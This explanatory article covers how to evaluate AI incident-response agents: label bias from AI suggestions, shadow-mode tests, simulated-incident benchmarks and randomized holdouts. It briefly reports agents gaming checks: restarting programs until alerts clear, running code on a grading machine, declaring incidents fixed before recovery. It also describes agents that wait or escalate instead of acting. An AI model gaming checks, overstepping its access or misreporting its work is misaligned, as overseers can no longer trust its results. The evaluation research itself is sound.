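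Guerdan and colleagues suggest testing a model built for one proxy against several others, because each proxy fails in its own way. If a new version of an agent agrees with responders more often but just as many user requests fail, it has probably become better at copying them. A list of acceptable mitigations is the most useful standard for the gold set, because experts can apply it to any incident with a good record, whoever handled it.

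### How Google and Datadog make their labels

An evaluator also has to check where each label came from. Google's responders start from the software's wording when they accept, modify or reject a suggested description of what they did. They know what they did, which limits the error this can introduce, but the label records the action taken, whether or not it was the best one. If AI Operator proposed the mitigation and the engineer approved it, the responder is confirming a description of the agent's own proposal.

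An engineer's decision can depend on the agent even if the label records it accurately. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at Amazon's Kiro service. Within 14 minutes, an agent had posted a diagnosis and a recommended action. The on-call engineer read the brief, weighed the decision it left open and typed one sentence. The record shows what the engineer decided after reading the agent's brief, which may differ from what they would have decided alone.

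Datadog's agent plays a larger part in producing the labels used to test it. Barton says each label contains the root cause and a snapshot of the signals available at the time. Datadog's engineers first wrote labels by hand from the company's own alerts, which took too many hours. The company then began building labels from customers' feedback on the agent's investigations and created them about ten times as fast. When reviewers could no longer keep up, Datadog had the agent prepare the labels for them. The agent turns a vague comment such as "it was slow" into a statement about latency in a particular service, and it builds a causal chain from the alert to the root cause. Reviewers check and refine the result. Validation time per label fell by more than 95% in one week, and Barton reports that the quality of the root causes rose by roughly 30%.

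The agent's answer can influence such a label at every stage. Customers comment on an investigation that the agent has already finished, the agent fills in what they left vague, and reviewers read its account before they form their own. Medical researchers call the result incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this bias arises when the test under study forms part of the reference standard, and that it makes the test look more accurate than it is. In Guerdan and colleagues' terms, the agent's answer changes the proxy but not the target.

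Datadog added unrelated services and errors to its test cases, which made the test harder but would not by itself correct a reference answer biased toward the agent. The company also looks for negative feedback and for scenarios its agent fails. These practices do help counter such bias, since a customer who has traced a fault may well know something the agent missed.

### Experiments on anchoring

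People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured how this affects a gold set. Five students with months of training annotated the grammatical structure of 360 sentences in randomly assigned roles. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch, a second corrected that annotation, and two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that marks grammatical structure. The correctors didn't know whether a person or a parser had produced the annotation. This gave three gold sets for the same sentences.

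| Gold set | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from human annotation | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well on the human-based set, but each beat the other on the set made from its own output. Each also scored higher on the other's set than on the human-based one, so having a different model propose the labels would reduce the bias but not remove it. The fifth student judged the disagreements without knowing the sources and preferred the human-based labels in about 57% to 64% of them, so the parsers' higher scores had come from worse labels.

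Suggestions from language models can have a larger effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to quotes from community conversations, some of them with suggestions from GPT-4. They scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false labels. Its F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. Overlap with GPT-4's labels at the usual majority threshold rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Choosing themes is subjective, so some of the suggestions may have been as good as the workers' own ideas. Root causes are usually less open to interpretation, and on-call engineers know their systems better than the crowdworkers knew the conversations.

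How a review is set up also affects what reviewers accept. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to enter the right value after rejecting a figure rejected fewer figures. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that took knowledge of the accounting rules to spot. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. It does suggest that a responder will more readily accept a suggested mitigation than modify it, and that a plausible but mistaken causal chain is the kind of error a reviewer would miss.

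The evidence on whether expertise protects people from wrong AI suggestions is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. But in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had only nine readers and 20 cases, false AI findings did not change the share of scans that very experienced readers called unremarkable. Expertise probably gives some protection, but a company shouldn't assume it gives enough.

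### Better labels that still favor the agent

AI suggestions can also improve labels. In *iSight* (2026), pathologists judged stained tissue images, saw a model's answers and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 68% to 70% on the location of the stain, from 57% to 60% on its intensity and from 52% to 56% on its quantity. Even when assisted labels are more accurate, evaluating agents against them can still rank two agents in the wrong order.

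In the worked example, suppose responders see the agent's proposal before recording which mitigation they think was correct, and adopt it in half of the 296 incidents where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Their labels improve from 79.5% correct to 82%. The company then tests a new agent that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the responders' and the old agent's.

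| | Truly correct | Score on unaided labels | Score on assisted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, which made the suggestions | 84.5% | 70.4% | 85.2% |
| New agent | 90.0% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

Scoring against the unaided labels understates both agents' performance but ranks them correctly. Scoring against the assisted labels puts the old agent nearly ten points ahead. As with the parsers, the mistakes left in the assisted labels are disproportionately the old agent's, and only the old agent gets credit for them. The danger is greatest when a company decides whether to replace its current agent by using labels that the agent helped to write.

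### What the companies' safeguards can catch

Google relies on its expert reviewers to check the agent's answers. Datadog scores each generated root cause for thoroughness, specificity and accuracy, and sends any that fall below a threshold to human reviewers. It also ran alignment studies comparing the agent's root causes with human judges' opinions.

These checks catch many errors, but they are weakest against convincing mistakes. A confidence threshold stops only the labels that look doubtful. An alignment study has the same weakness as ordinary review if the judges read the agent's explanation first, and Barton doesn't say whether they did. Datadog has reduced human involvement as its confidence in the pipeline has grown, so fewer people can notice a shared blind spot.

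Google already applies a stricter principle to software development, where Papapanagiotou and colleagues require the agent that writes code to be isolated from the agent that reviews it or writes its tests. This is meant to keep one agent's mistaken assumptions out of the other's work. The same separation would make sense for incident labels.

Independent experts don't guarantee the truth either. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI model. The images came from a public collection, and measured against its labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the model to 65.3% with it. A new panel, which saw neither those labels nor the AI's output, judged 23 of the images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a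 difference that could be due to chance. The model had learned from the public collection's labels, and its apparent benefit was concentrated on the images the panel couldn't classify. But the panel's members often disagreed about the exact grade, and Baltay and colleagues don't claim that the panel was closer to the truth. Incident reviewers should likewise be free to mark a case as indeterminate, and the evaluator should report the score with and without those cases.

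### Rules for labeling

The best way to keep an agent's answer from influencing the label is to label the incident before seeing that answer. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedic AI, recommends that researchers state whether the people who set the reference standard were blind to the model's output. Companies could adopt the same practice for gold sets. During an outage, nobody should hide useful information from the responder, so the blind label has to come from a second engineer, working afterward from the telemetry and change logs with the agent's notes removed. The action log also needs editing, because a rollback by the agent would reveal its answer.

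For minor incidents, the responder can enter a first hypothesis before opening the agent's brief. Baltay and colleagues included this step in their experiment, and it did not measurably harm the students' judgment: their first answers were about as accurate as their answers in the session without AI. The step would delay an on-call engineer by some seconds.

The company should also record who proposed each label. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises clinicians to keep their initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and to examine changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. An incident record should contain the same three entries, plus the agent's version and whether the reviewer edited its suggestion. An evaluator can then leave out labels proposed by either agent being compared.

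Blind labels cost too much to collect for every incident, but a random subset is enough to measure how much assisted labels favor the agent. Suppose a company draws 200 incidents and has one person label each incident blind and another label it with the agent's help. If the agent is correct under the assisted label but wrong under the blind one in 20 incidents, and the reverse never happens, assisted labeling has raised its score by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. The subset has to include incidents on which the agent and the responder agreed. In the worked example, both were wrong in 32 of those incidents, and a review of disagreements alone would miss them.

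## Testing the agent without letting it act: shadow mode and simulated incidents

Once a company has labels it trusts, it can test an agent before giving it any power to change the live system. In shadow mode, the agent runs on live incidents and the company records its proposals without carrying them out, so nobody learns what the agent's actions would have led to. Engineers can find that out in a simulated incident, where they break a test system on purpose and let the agent try to repair it, but someone has to choose which faults to introduce.

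### Running a shadow-mode test

The evaluator first freezes the agent's version, including the underlying model, its instructions, its tools and any memory of earlier incidents, because small changes can have wide effects. Barton describes how Datadog added the name of the affected service to the information its agent starts with. The change worked in a few internal test cases, but it also pulled in irrelevant signals and made unrelated investigations worse. A team that changes the agent partway through a shadow test should count the results before and after the change separately.

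During the test, the agent receives each alert at the same moment as the on-call engineer and has read-only access to the monitoring data. Read-only access is enough for much of the work. In SREGym, a benchmark of simulated failures by Clark and colleagues, agents issued about 19 to 28 read commands before first trying to change anything. The agent must not see the engineer's messages, notes or commands, and the engineer must not see the agent's proposals. Each proposal goes into a log with the time and the evidence the agent had read by then.

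The time of a proposal matters because a correct one helps little once the responder has found the answer. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* measured how early a hospital program warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023, the median lead time was 0 minutes.

After each incident, the evaluator compares the agent's proposal with what the responder did. Disagreements and a random sample of the agreements go to expert reviewers who don't know which action came from the agent.

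Hiding the agent's proposals from responders is easy to defend while nobody knows whether they help. It becomes harder to defend if the agent turns out to be good, because users then wait while responders look for an answer the agent has already logged. A company can limit this delay by releasing the proposal when an incident becomes severe or has lasted, say, 30 minutes. The evaluator then compares only what the agent and the responder concluded before the release.

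### Silent trials in medicine

Medical researchers call the same procedure a silent trial. Its main advantage, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, is that the data come from the real mix of cases, equipment and working habits, which the training data may not reflect.

*The silent trial* describes a model built to predict obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, when it ran on new patients. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. The doctors had not seen the predictions, so the initial failure did not affect anyone's treatment. An incident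 agent could fail in a similar way after a company changes its log format or moves its services to a new platform.

Silent trials vary greatly in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered work published from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 relevant studies among 891 articles. The studies differed widely in their terms, descriptions and reasons for running a trial, and had no formal guidelines to follow. They also differed in how they measured whether a tool worked, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, told MedBound Times that some trials used metrics with no clinical use and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A vendor's claim that its agent passed a shadow-mode test therefore means little until the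 vendor explains what it measured.

### Outcomes where the agent and the responder differ

In the worked example, the agent and the human responders choose the same mitigation in 704 of the 1,000 incidents each month and different ones in the other 296. Shadow mode records the following.

| | Incidents | Outcome of the human's action | Outcome of the agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | 704 | Known | Known, apart from timing |
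| Different actions | 296 | Known | Unknown |

Timing aside, replacing the human with the agent changes nothing in the 704 incidents. The whole effect comes from the others:

average effect = share of incidents where they differ × E[Y(agent's action) − Y(human's action)]

Here E is the average over the incidents where the agent and the humans differ. Suppose the humans took an average of 60 minutes to mitigate these 296 incidents. The shadow log would be the same whether the agent's actions would have taken an average of 40 minutes, or 100 minutes because a wrong action first made things worse. At 40 minutes, using the agent saves 0.296 × 20, or about 6 minutes per incident, averaged over all the month's incidents. At 100 minutes, it adds about 12 minutes per incident.

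Blind reviewers can partly determine whether the agent or the human makes better decisions. In this example, they would find that the agent was right in 173 of the 296 incidents and the human in 123, a lead of 5 percentage points for the agent over the month. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) proposes a shadow pilot of two to four weeks, although it tested its system on only one simulated scenario. With about 500 incidents in two weeks, the margin of error on the agent's lead is 4.7 points, almost as large as the lead. After four weeks, it is 3.4 points. A company with 50 incidents a month would need far longer to reach similar precision.

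The reviewers' verdicts still don't measure how many minutes the harm would have lasted or how many requests would have failed. *AI as an intervention* recommends that a silent trial measure a nearby outcome correlated with the one people care about. The correctness of the proposed mitigation is one such outcome. Even when the agent and the human chose the same action, the evaluator has to make an assumption about timing. A rollback at minute 4 would usually have ended the harm sooner than the same rollback at minute 25, but not if the service was receiving a configuration push at minute 4.

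### Leakage from the responder's work

An agent in shadow mode can look better than it is if its inputs reveal what the responder has already worked out, a problem researchers call label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured it in the Epic sepsis model, the hospital program whose warnings had a median lead time of zero. The model updates a patient's risk score every 20 minutes from the hospital's records. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures, lactate tests, antibiotics or fluids, and these orders enter the same records. In about 85% of sepsis cases, the first such order came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

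The researchers took 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and scored the model three times with progressively earlier cutoffs.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

Much of the model's apparent skill came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model also had less data at the earlier cutoffs. Not every model depends on treatment in this way. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, removing predictions made after orders for blood cultures and antibiotics lowered the AUROC slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others. The 2024 figures also don't describe Epic's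 current product, an updated model that scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

An incident agent can learn the responder's conclusion from a chat message or a renamed ticket. Blocking access to these is fairly easy, but the effects of the responder's actions are harder to hide because they appear in the telemetry the agent needs. When traffic drains from one cluster, the agent can tell which cluster the responder suspects, and a falling error rate shows that the last change worked.

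The effect on the score depends on what information leaks to the agent. If the agent reads the responder's notes and adopts the responder's answer in half of the 296 incidents where they would otherwise have differed, agreement rises from 70.4% to 85.2%. But the agent's accuracy falls from 84.5% to 82%, because the responder is wrong more often than the agent in those incidents. If the agent instead reads the recovering metrics and copies only mitigations that worked, in half of the 123 incidents where only the human was right, its accuracy appears to rise to about 91%, but it would lose that gain once it had to respond first.

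Kamran and colleagues' method applies well here. The evaluator can score the agent's latest proposal at three points: just before the responder's first change to the system, just before the mitigation, and when the incident closes. Some improvement between these points is legitimate, because evidence accumulates during an incident. But if most of the agent's correct answers appear only after the responder has acted, the score for the whole incident is a poor measure of how the agent would do alone. The earliest score is the safest to report.

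Replays of past incidents, such as Datadog's, need the same cutoff. If the stored telemetry extends past the responder's first change, the agent can infer the answer from what happened next.

### Divergence and the evidence from driving

Even without leakage, a shadow run stops showing how the agent would handle an incident once the responder takes a step the agent wouldn't have taken. Suppose the agent proposes draining traffic from a cluster at minute 5, and the responder instead restarts a program there at minute 6. The agent's next proposal is then based on a restarted program in a cluster still serving traffic, when the agent would have drained that cluster if it had been in charge.

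The evaluator can avoid this problem by scoring only what the agent proposed before the first difference, but many agents need more than one attempt. On SREGym, agents that started with a wrong diagnosis still fixed the failure in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Some detected that the failure persisted and tried another fix. One agent, Stratus, made an average of 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Shadow mode would record only the first attempt and miss both the eventual recovery and any damage done along the way.

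Researchers on automated driving have compared the two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, a driving program proposes a path while watching a recorded drive, but its proposals don't change where the car goes. In a closed-loop test, the program steers a simulated car and has to respond to the results of its own steering. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests score a program in situations an expert driver got into, while closed-loop tests score it in situations that its own driving led to. Open-loop tests therefore can't measure how errors accumulate or whether the program recovers from them, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

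*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven programs, the distance between the proposed path and the recorded one had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score (−0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller distances always went with better driving). The program that stayed closest to the recorded path had the second-worst driving score. The paper also cites an earlier finding that a simple network given only the car's speed and acceleration, with no information about the road, could match the best programs on a popular open-loop benchmark.

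NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, uses an open-loop measure that predicts closed-loop scores much better. It replays recorded traffic but checks whether the proposed path would cause a collision, leave the road or fail to make progress. Across eight programs, its score had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score, though it still ranked some of them in the wrong order. SafeDrive, the most cautious program, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalizes driving too slowly.

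*DriveE2E* (2025) also found that different programs came first in its open-loop and closed-loop tests, but the same program came last in both. Open-loop scores can therefore help reject weak candidates even when they can't rank the strong ones. These samples are small. The gap between the two kinds of test may also be narrower for incidents, because an incident agent makes far fewer decisions than a driving program.

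The driving results are another reason to score proposals against a list of acceptable mitigations rather than by how closely they match the human trajectory. The evaluator should also score a simple rule that always proposes the most common past mitigation for each type of alert. If the rule scores nearly as well as the agent, the incidents are too easy to reveal much. An agent that often proposes to wait or escalate may look safe in shadow mode, as SafeDrive did on NAVSIM, but leave users waiting once it can act.

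### What simulated incidents add

Engineers can reset a simulated system and inject the same fault again to compare the results of two actions from nearly the same starting point. They can also ask people to repair the same faults. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a database benchmark in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system 17.9%. A comparison like this shows both Y(human alone) and Y(agent alone) for the same kind of failure, which no live incident can do.

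Incident-Arena, SREGym and *SRE-Marathon* are benchmarks of simulated incidents, and *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) is one for security alerts at Amazon Web Services (AWS). SREGym-Lite, a smaller version of SREGym, became widely known in October 2026 when *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported a perfect score for an agent from the company Cognition.

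| Benchmark | Source of the faults | Scoring | Size | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | Researchers inject them into test applications | A language model grades the diagnosis; a program checks the repair | 90 problems | 60.7% diagnosed and repaired |
| SREGym-Lite | A selection from SREGym | As for SREGym | 17 faults | 100% |
| Incident-Arena | People wrote them for three realistic applications | Programs check recovery and safety | 20 tasks | 64.3% |
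| SRE-Marathon | A catalog of 700 faults in three applications | A program scores recorded evidence | About 60 faults per run | 41.3 out of 100 |
| SIR-Bench | AWS restaged patterns from its own records | Experts labeled each case | 794 cases | 97.1% of attacks detected, 73.4% of false alarms rejected |

The scores are not comparable with each other, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and researchers ran them with different models.

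### Cognition's 100% on SREGym

Rachleff and colleagues state that their agent, Devin Oncall, "saturated the benchmark with 100% end-to-end success". Their chart shows that this score is for SREGym-Lite, which has 17 faults, not the full set of 90. Cognition ran the evaluation itself. The public leaderboard also listed another company's agent, CloudThinker, at 100%.

The result does show rapid progress. In the same chart, the best score for Claude Sonnet 5, released a few months earlier, is 45.1%. But the best full-set result in Clark and colleagues' paper came from Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6, an older model, so the difference between 60.7% and 100% reflects newer models and better agents as well as a smaller test. With only 17 faults, a perfect score would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 80%, even if Cognition had drawn the faults at random from a much larger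 collection. The set may also have changed recently, since Fu and colleagues listed 21 faults in it in September.

Devin Oncall scored 100% on SREGym-Lite with two models. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, also had the best result on Incident-Arena, at 64.3%. It ran in a different agent there, OpenAI's Codex, but the gap suggests that a perfect score on SREGym-Lite doesn't carry over to harder simulations. Rachleff and colleagues themselves describe the benchmark's systems as contained, and write that agents in real production systems still stop at the first plausible root cause.

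### Failures that only a live test reveals

Incident-Arena tests for problems that an evaluator would miss by checking only the proposed fix. Its tasks run on an online shop, a business-management program and a chat application modeled on Slack. After the agent declares the incident over, a program measures speed, errors and completed requests under fresh traffic for three minutes. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent stayed within its permissions and left protected data intact.

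Across ten combinations of model and agent, 1,638 runs included every action in the reference solution. Only 966 of them (59%) passed the benchmark's checks, though a reviewer who looked only for the right fix would have passed them all. In 340 of the failed runs, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered when the agent declared itself finished. Sometimes a backlog was still draining, and sometimes the agent hadn't cleaned up damage left by the fault. Another 329 failed a safety check, often because the agent made the right change and then kept adjusting settings until it had undone its own work.

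SRE-Marathon compares each agent with a run that has the same schedule of faults but no intervention. Faults overlap and disappear on their own after four to twelve minutes, and the agent gets a turn every two minutes. The best method, which combined a rule-based program for grouping alerts with a language model, scored 41.3. A set of fixed rules with no language model scored 33.5 and beat nearly all the others. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Users experienced about 50% more slow or failed requests than with no intervention in the worst case, and 23% fewer in the best. The tests used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on a budget of under $8 per run, so stronger models would probably do better. The runs also averaged six simultaneous faults, much more than most engineers face. One of the agents that handled no faults from start to finish under this full load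 handled 16.7% of them when a run had only five.

A simulation's checks must be designed so that agents can't pass them without fixing anything. Clark and colleagues report that in an older benchmark, ITBench, an agent could pass 8 of the 18 mitigation problems by restarting programs until the alert cleared. Fu and colleagues check that each task's reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. In an early version of one task, an agent still found a way to run its own code on the grading machine.

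### Staged attacks

AWS built SIR-Bench from 129 patterns in its security team's records. Its software sets up a cloud environment like the original, carries out the attack from a separate account and collects the resulting logs. Engineers then label what a good investigation should find. The AWS agent missed 14 of 475 attacks and raised 85 false alarms on 319 harmless cases. Begimher and colleagues estimate that human analysts detect 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, but those figures come from operational records, not the same cases.

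A language model produced most of the 794 cases by changing names, regions, timing and techniques in the original 129 patterns. An agent that misunderstands one pattern will probably fail on many of its variants, so the results are not independent and the effective sample is smaller than 794. AWS also turned some real false alarms into attacks by adding malicious actions to the same setting, so the benchmark's mix of attacks and false alarms no longer matches what the security team saw. In a center where nearly every alert is harmless, an agent with this rejection rate would escalate about a quarter of the alerts.

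Staged attacks can also test whether an agent looks beyond security alerts. For *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out ten intrusions on cloud machines and gave agents a frozen copy of each disk along with the security product's alerts. The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%. Agents reliably found what the alerts pointed to but struggled to find traces that had set off no alert. Because the disks were frozen, the agents could only write a repair plan, which the researchers could grade without seeing whether it would have worked.

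### Faults that people already understand

Engineers need to be able to describe a fault to inject it and know what a repaired system looks like to score the repair, so simulated incidents come from failures that people already understand. SRE-Marathon includes a fault in its catalog only if injecting it reproduces the intended failure and the system recovers afterward. It bases the proportions of code errors, configuration errors and other categories on a study of incidents at a large cloud service. This makes the mix more realistic, but the catalog still can't include failures that nobody managed to explain.

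SREGym gives some idea of how much this matters. Of its 90 problems, 34 come from older benchmarks, 43 are similar to those, and 13 involve new kinds of failure such as faulty disks or several interacting faults. Claude Code solved 60.8% of the older problems and 28.2% of the new kinds. Its score on the new kinds rose to 48.7% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, so 13 problems are too few for a precise figure. But all four combinations of agent and model did worse on the new kinds than on the older problems, with or without the disturbances. On a problem with intermittent disk errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk.

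Clark and colleagues knew the answers even to those 13 problems, which were new only to the benchmark. In the worked example, the agent is right on 95% of routine incidents and 60% of novel ones. It would score about 90% instead of 84.5% on a test set with SREGym's proportions, 77 familiar problems and 13 new ones. Reweighting the results to match the company's own mix of incidents corrects this only if the simulated novel failures are as hard as the real ones.

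Engineers can make a simulation more relevant by building it from the disagreements found in shadow mode. They could draw 60 of the 296 at random, recreate each failure in a test system and carry out the action the agent proposed. This would supply some of the outcomes missing from the shadow log and estimate, to within about 12 percentage points, how often the agent's action works. They won't be able to recreate every failure, and those they can't are likely to be the least understood. The evaluator should report how many they left out rather than replace them with easier cases, which would bias the result.

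### When humans no longer respond first

Shadow mode works only while a human responds independently of the agent, so it suits the period before deployment and becomes less useful as the agent handles more incidents. Rachleff and colleagues report that at one customer, Reducto, Devin now handles most engineering alerts first and often repairs medium-severity problems before it pages an engineer. Reducto's chief technology officer says that "for the most part" engineers no longer get paged. If this vendor's account is accurate, a shadow test at Reducto would have few human decisions to compare with the agent's.

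In the worked example, the agent eventually handles 590 of the 1,000 monthly incidents alone. The company can still run a new version in shadow on those incidents, but that compares the new agent with the old one, and high agreement might only mean that they make the same mistakes. Humans handle the other 410, but when an engineer takes over an incident that the agent escalated, the engineer's decisions are no longer independent of the agent's. Shadow mode then needs incidents that go to people first, which a company can provide by reserving a random share for human responders.

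Simulated incidents can test the agent regardless of who responds to real ones. But someone has to understand new failures well enough to simulate them, and if the agent investigates nearly all of these failures, its explanations will increasingly determine what goes into the tests.

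## Keeping a random share of incidents for human responders

In a randomized holdout, a company randomly assigns human responders a share of the incidents that its agent could have handled. This gives the company fresh human trajectories for every kind of incident in the sample. The company also sees the results of both agent and human actions across comparable incidents, which shadow mode can't provide.

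The two groups are comparable because incidents are assigned at random, regardless of their characteristics. Even a customer's phone call that nobody logged is as likely to precede a held-out incident as one that the agent handles. The average outcome in the held-out group therefore estimates E[Y(human alone)] for all incidents in the draw, and the average in the other group estimates E[Y(agent alone)]. The evaluator can subtract one from the other to compare them without knowing what made the incidents hard. One group may still get more of the hard incidents by chance, but the margin of error allows for that and shrinks as the groups grow.

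When people or software choose the groups, a margin of error does not account for other differences between them. Diviner is an agent at Meta that investigates incidents and leaves the mitigation to engineers. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that incidents in which it assisted took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation than others, with a 95% interval of 45.7% to 57.9%. The interval is narrow because Meta has thousands of incidents, but it accounts only for chance variation. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the gap may also reflect differences in adoption, incident mix, staffing or monitoring. The reduction was only 0–10% where teams had not written their own diagnostic procedures for Diviner. Those procedures may explain the difference, or the teams that wrote them may already have been better organized.

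### Withholding the agent's action or its advice

A company can randomize whether the agent acts or whether a human responder sees its advice, and the two experiments answer different questions.

| What chance decides | One group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent acts, with its notes hidden from responders | Human alone | Agent alone |
| Whether the agent acts, with its notes passed to responders | Human with agent | Agent alone |
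| Whether a responder sees the agent's advice | Human alone | Human with agent |

Google ran an A/B test that randomly assigned access to Incident Hypothesis, a tool that gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and some steps for checking it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the tool cut mean time to mitigation by 10%. They don't disclose the number of incidents, the margin of error, whether Google randomized incidents, engineers or teams, or whether wrong hypotheses made any outages worse. Engineers in the comparison group may also have had Google's other AI tools, in which case they weren't a human-only baseline.

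The number of incidents matters because outages vary widely in length. If about two-thirds of them lasted between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical duration, a test would need about 1,400 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% cut. Google may well have had that many. The same white paper doesn't mention an A/B test for its larger figure, a 44% reduction from investigation dashboards. Neither figure measures how well AI Operator does when it acts alone.

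Advice can also make people worse at catching the agent's mistakes. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group saw the emails in random order. A second group saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, without knowing that an agent had sorted them. A third group also saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. Each queue included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group.

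The agent still helped overall. Bono estimates that analysts could find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and that 83% of the gain came from no longer reviewing emails the agent had judged harmless. The study used test emails and artificial wrong verdicts, and Microsoft sells the agent. A company that wants to measure both "human alone" and "human with agent" can split the holdout and give the agent's notes to half of the responders.

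### The unit of assignment

Randomizing each incident separately gives the most information, but engineers may apply what they learn from incidents in one group to those in the other. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with medical risk scores, where staff who learn how a score behaves may apply that knowledge to patients without one. One remedy is to have different people handle the two groups.

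A company could instead switch the agent off for whole shifts, chosen at random. Incidents in one shift tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. Statisticians multiply the required sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of incidents per shift and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 11 incidents per shift and ρ = 0.05, the company needs 1.5 times as many. Randomizing by service is harder still, because a 5% holdout in a company with 40 services would consist of two services, and their peculiarities could decide the result.

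Whatever the unit of randomization, twenty alerts set off by one fault should share a single random assignment. If the agent handles ten of them and a human handles the rest, both are working on the same outage, and the outcomes can't be attributed to either alone.

### Strata, overrides and records

A company can draw the holdout separately within each severity level, so that no level ends up nearly empty when the holdout is small. It can also use different rates, such as 10% of minor incidents and 1% of serious ones. If the rate is zero for some incidents, overlap fails and the results don't apply to them.

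Engineers will sometimes need to overrule the draw. Moving an incident to the other group after the draw can ruin the comparison, so the company should identify as many of these cases as possible beforehand and leave them out of the experiment, which keeps the groups comparable. It can also suspend the draw while Google's "Red Button", or an equivalent, is in force.

Suppose the agent and the humans are both right on 85% of ordinary incidents and 40% of difficult ones, and one incident in ten is difficult. The company assigns 950 incidents to the agent and 50 to humans. Engineers then take the 95 difficult ones back from the agent.

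| Incidents grouped by | Agent right | Humans right |
|---|---|---|
| Who handled them | 85.0% of 855 | 54.0% of 145 |
| Original assignment | 80.5% of 950 | 80.5% of 50 |

Grouping incidents by who handled them gives the agent a false lead of 31 points. The evaluator should therefore analyze each incident in the group it was randomly assigned to, regardless of who ended up handling it. Trial statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of assigning incidents to the agent, including any overrides, which is the effect the company would get if it made that assignment its policy.

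Overrides make a real difference harder to detect. If engineers hand a fifth of the held-out incidents to the agent because they are busy, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 4, and detecting it takes about one and a half times as many incidents.

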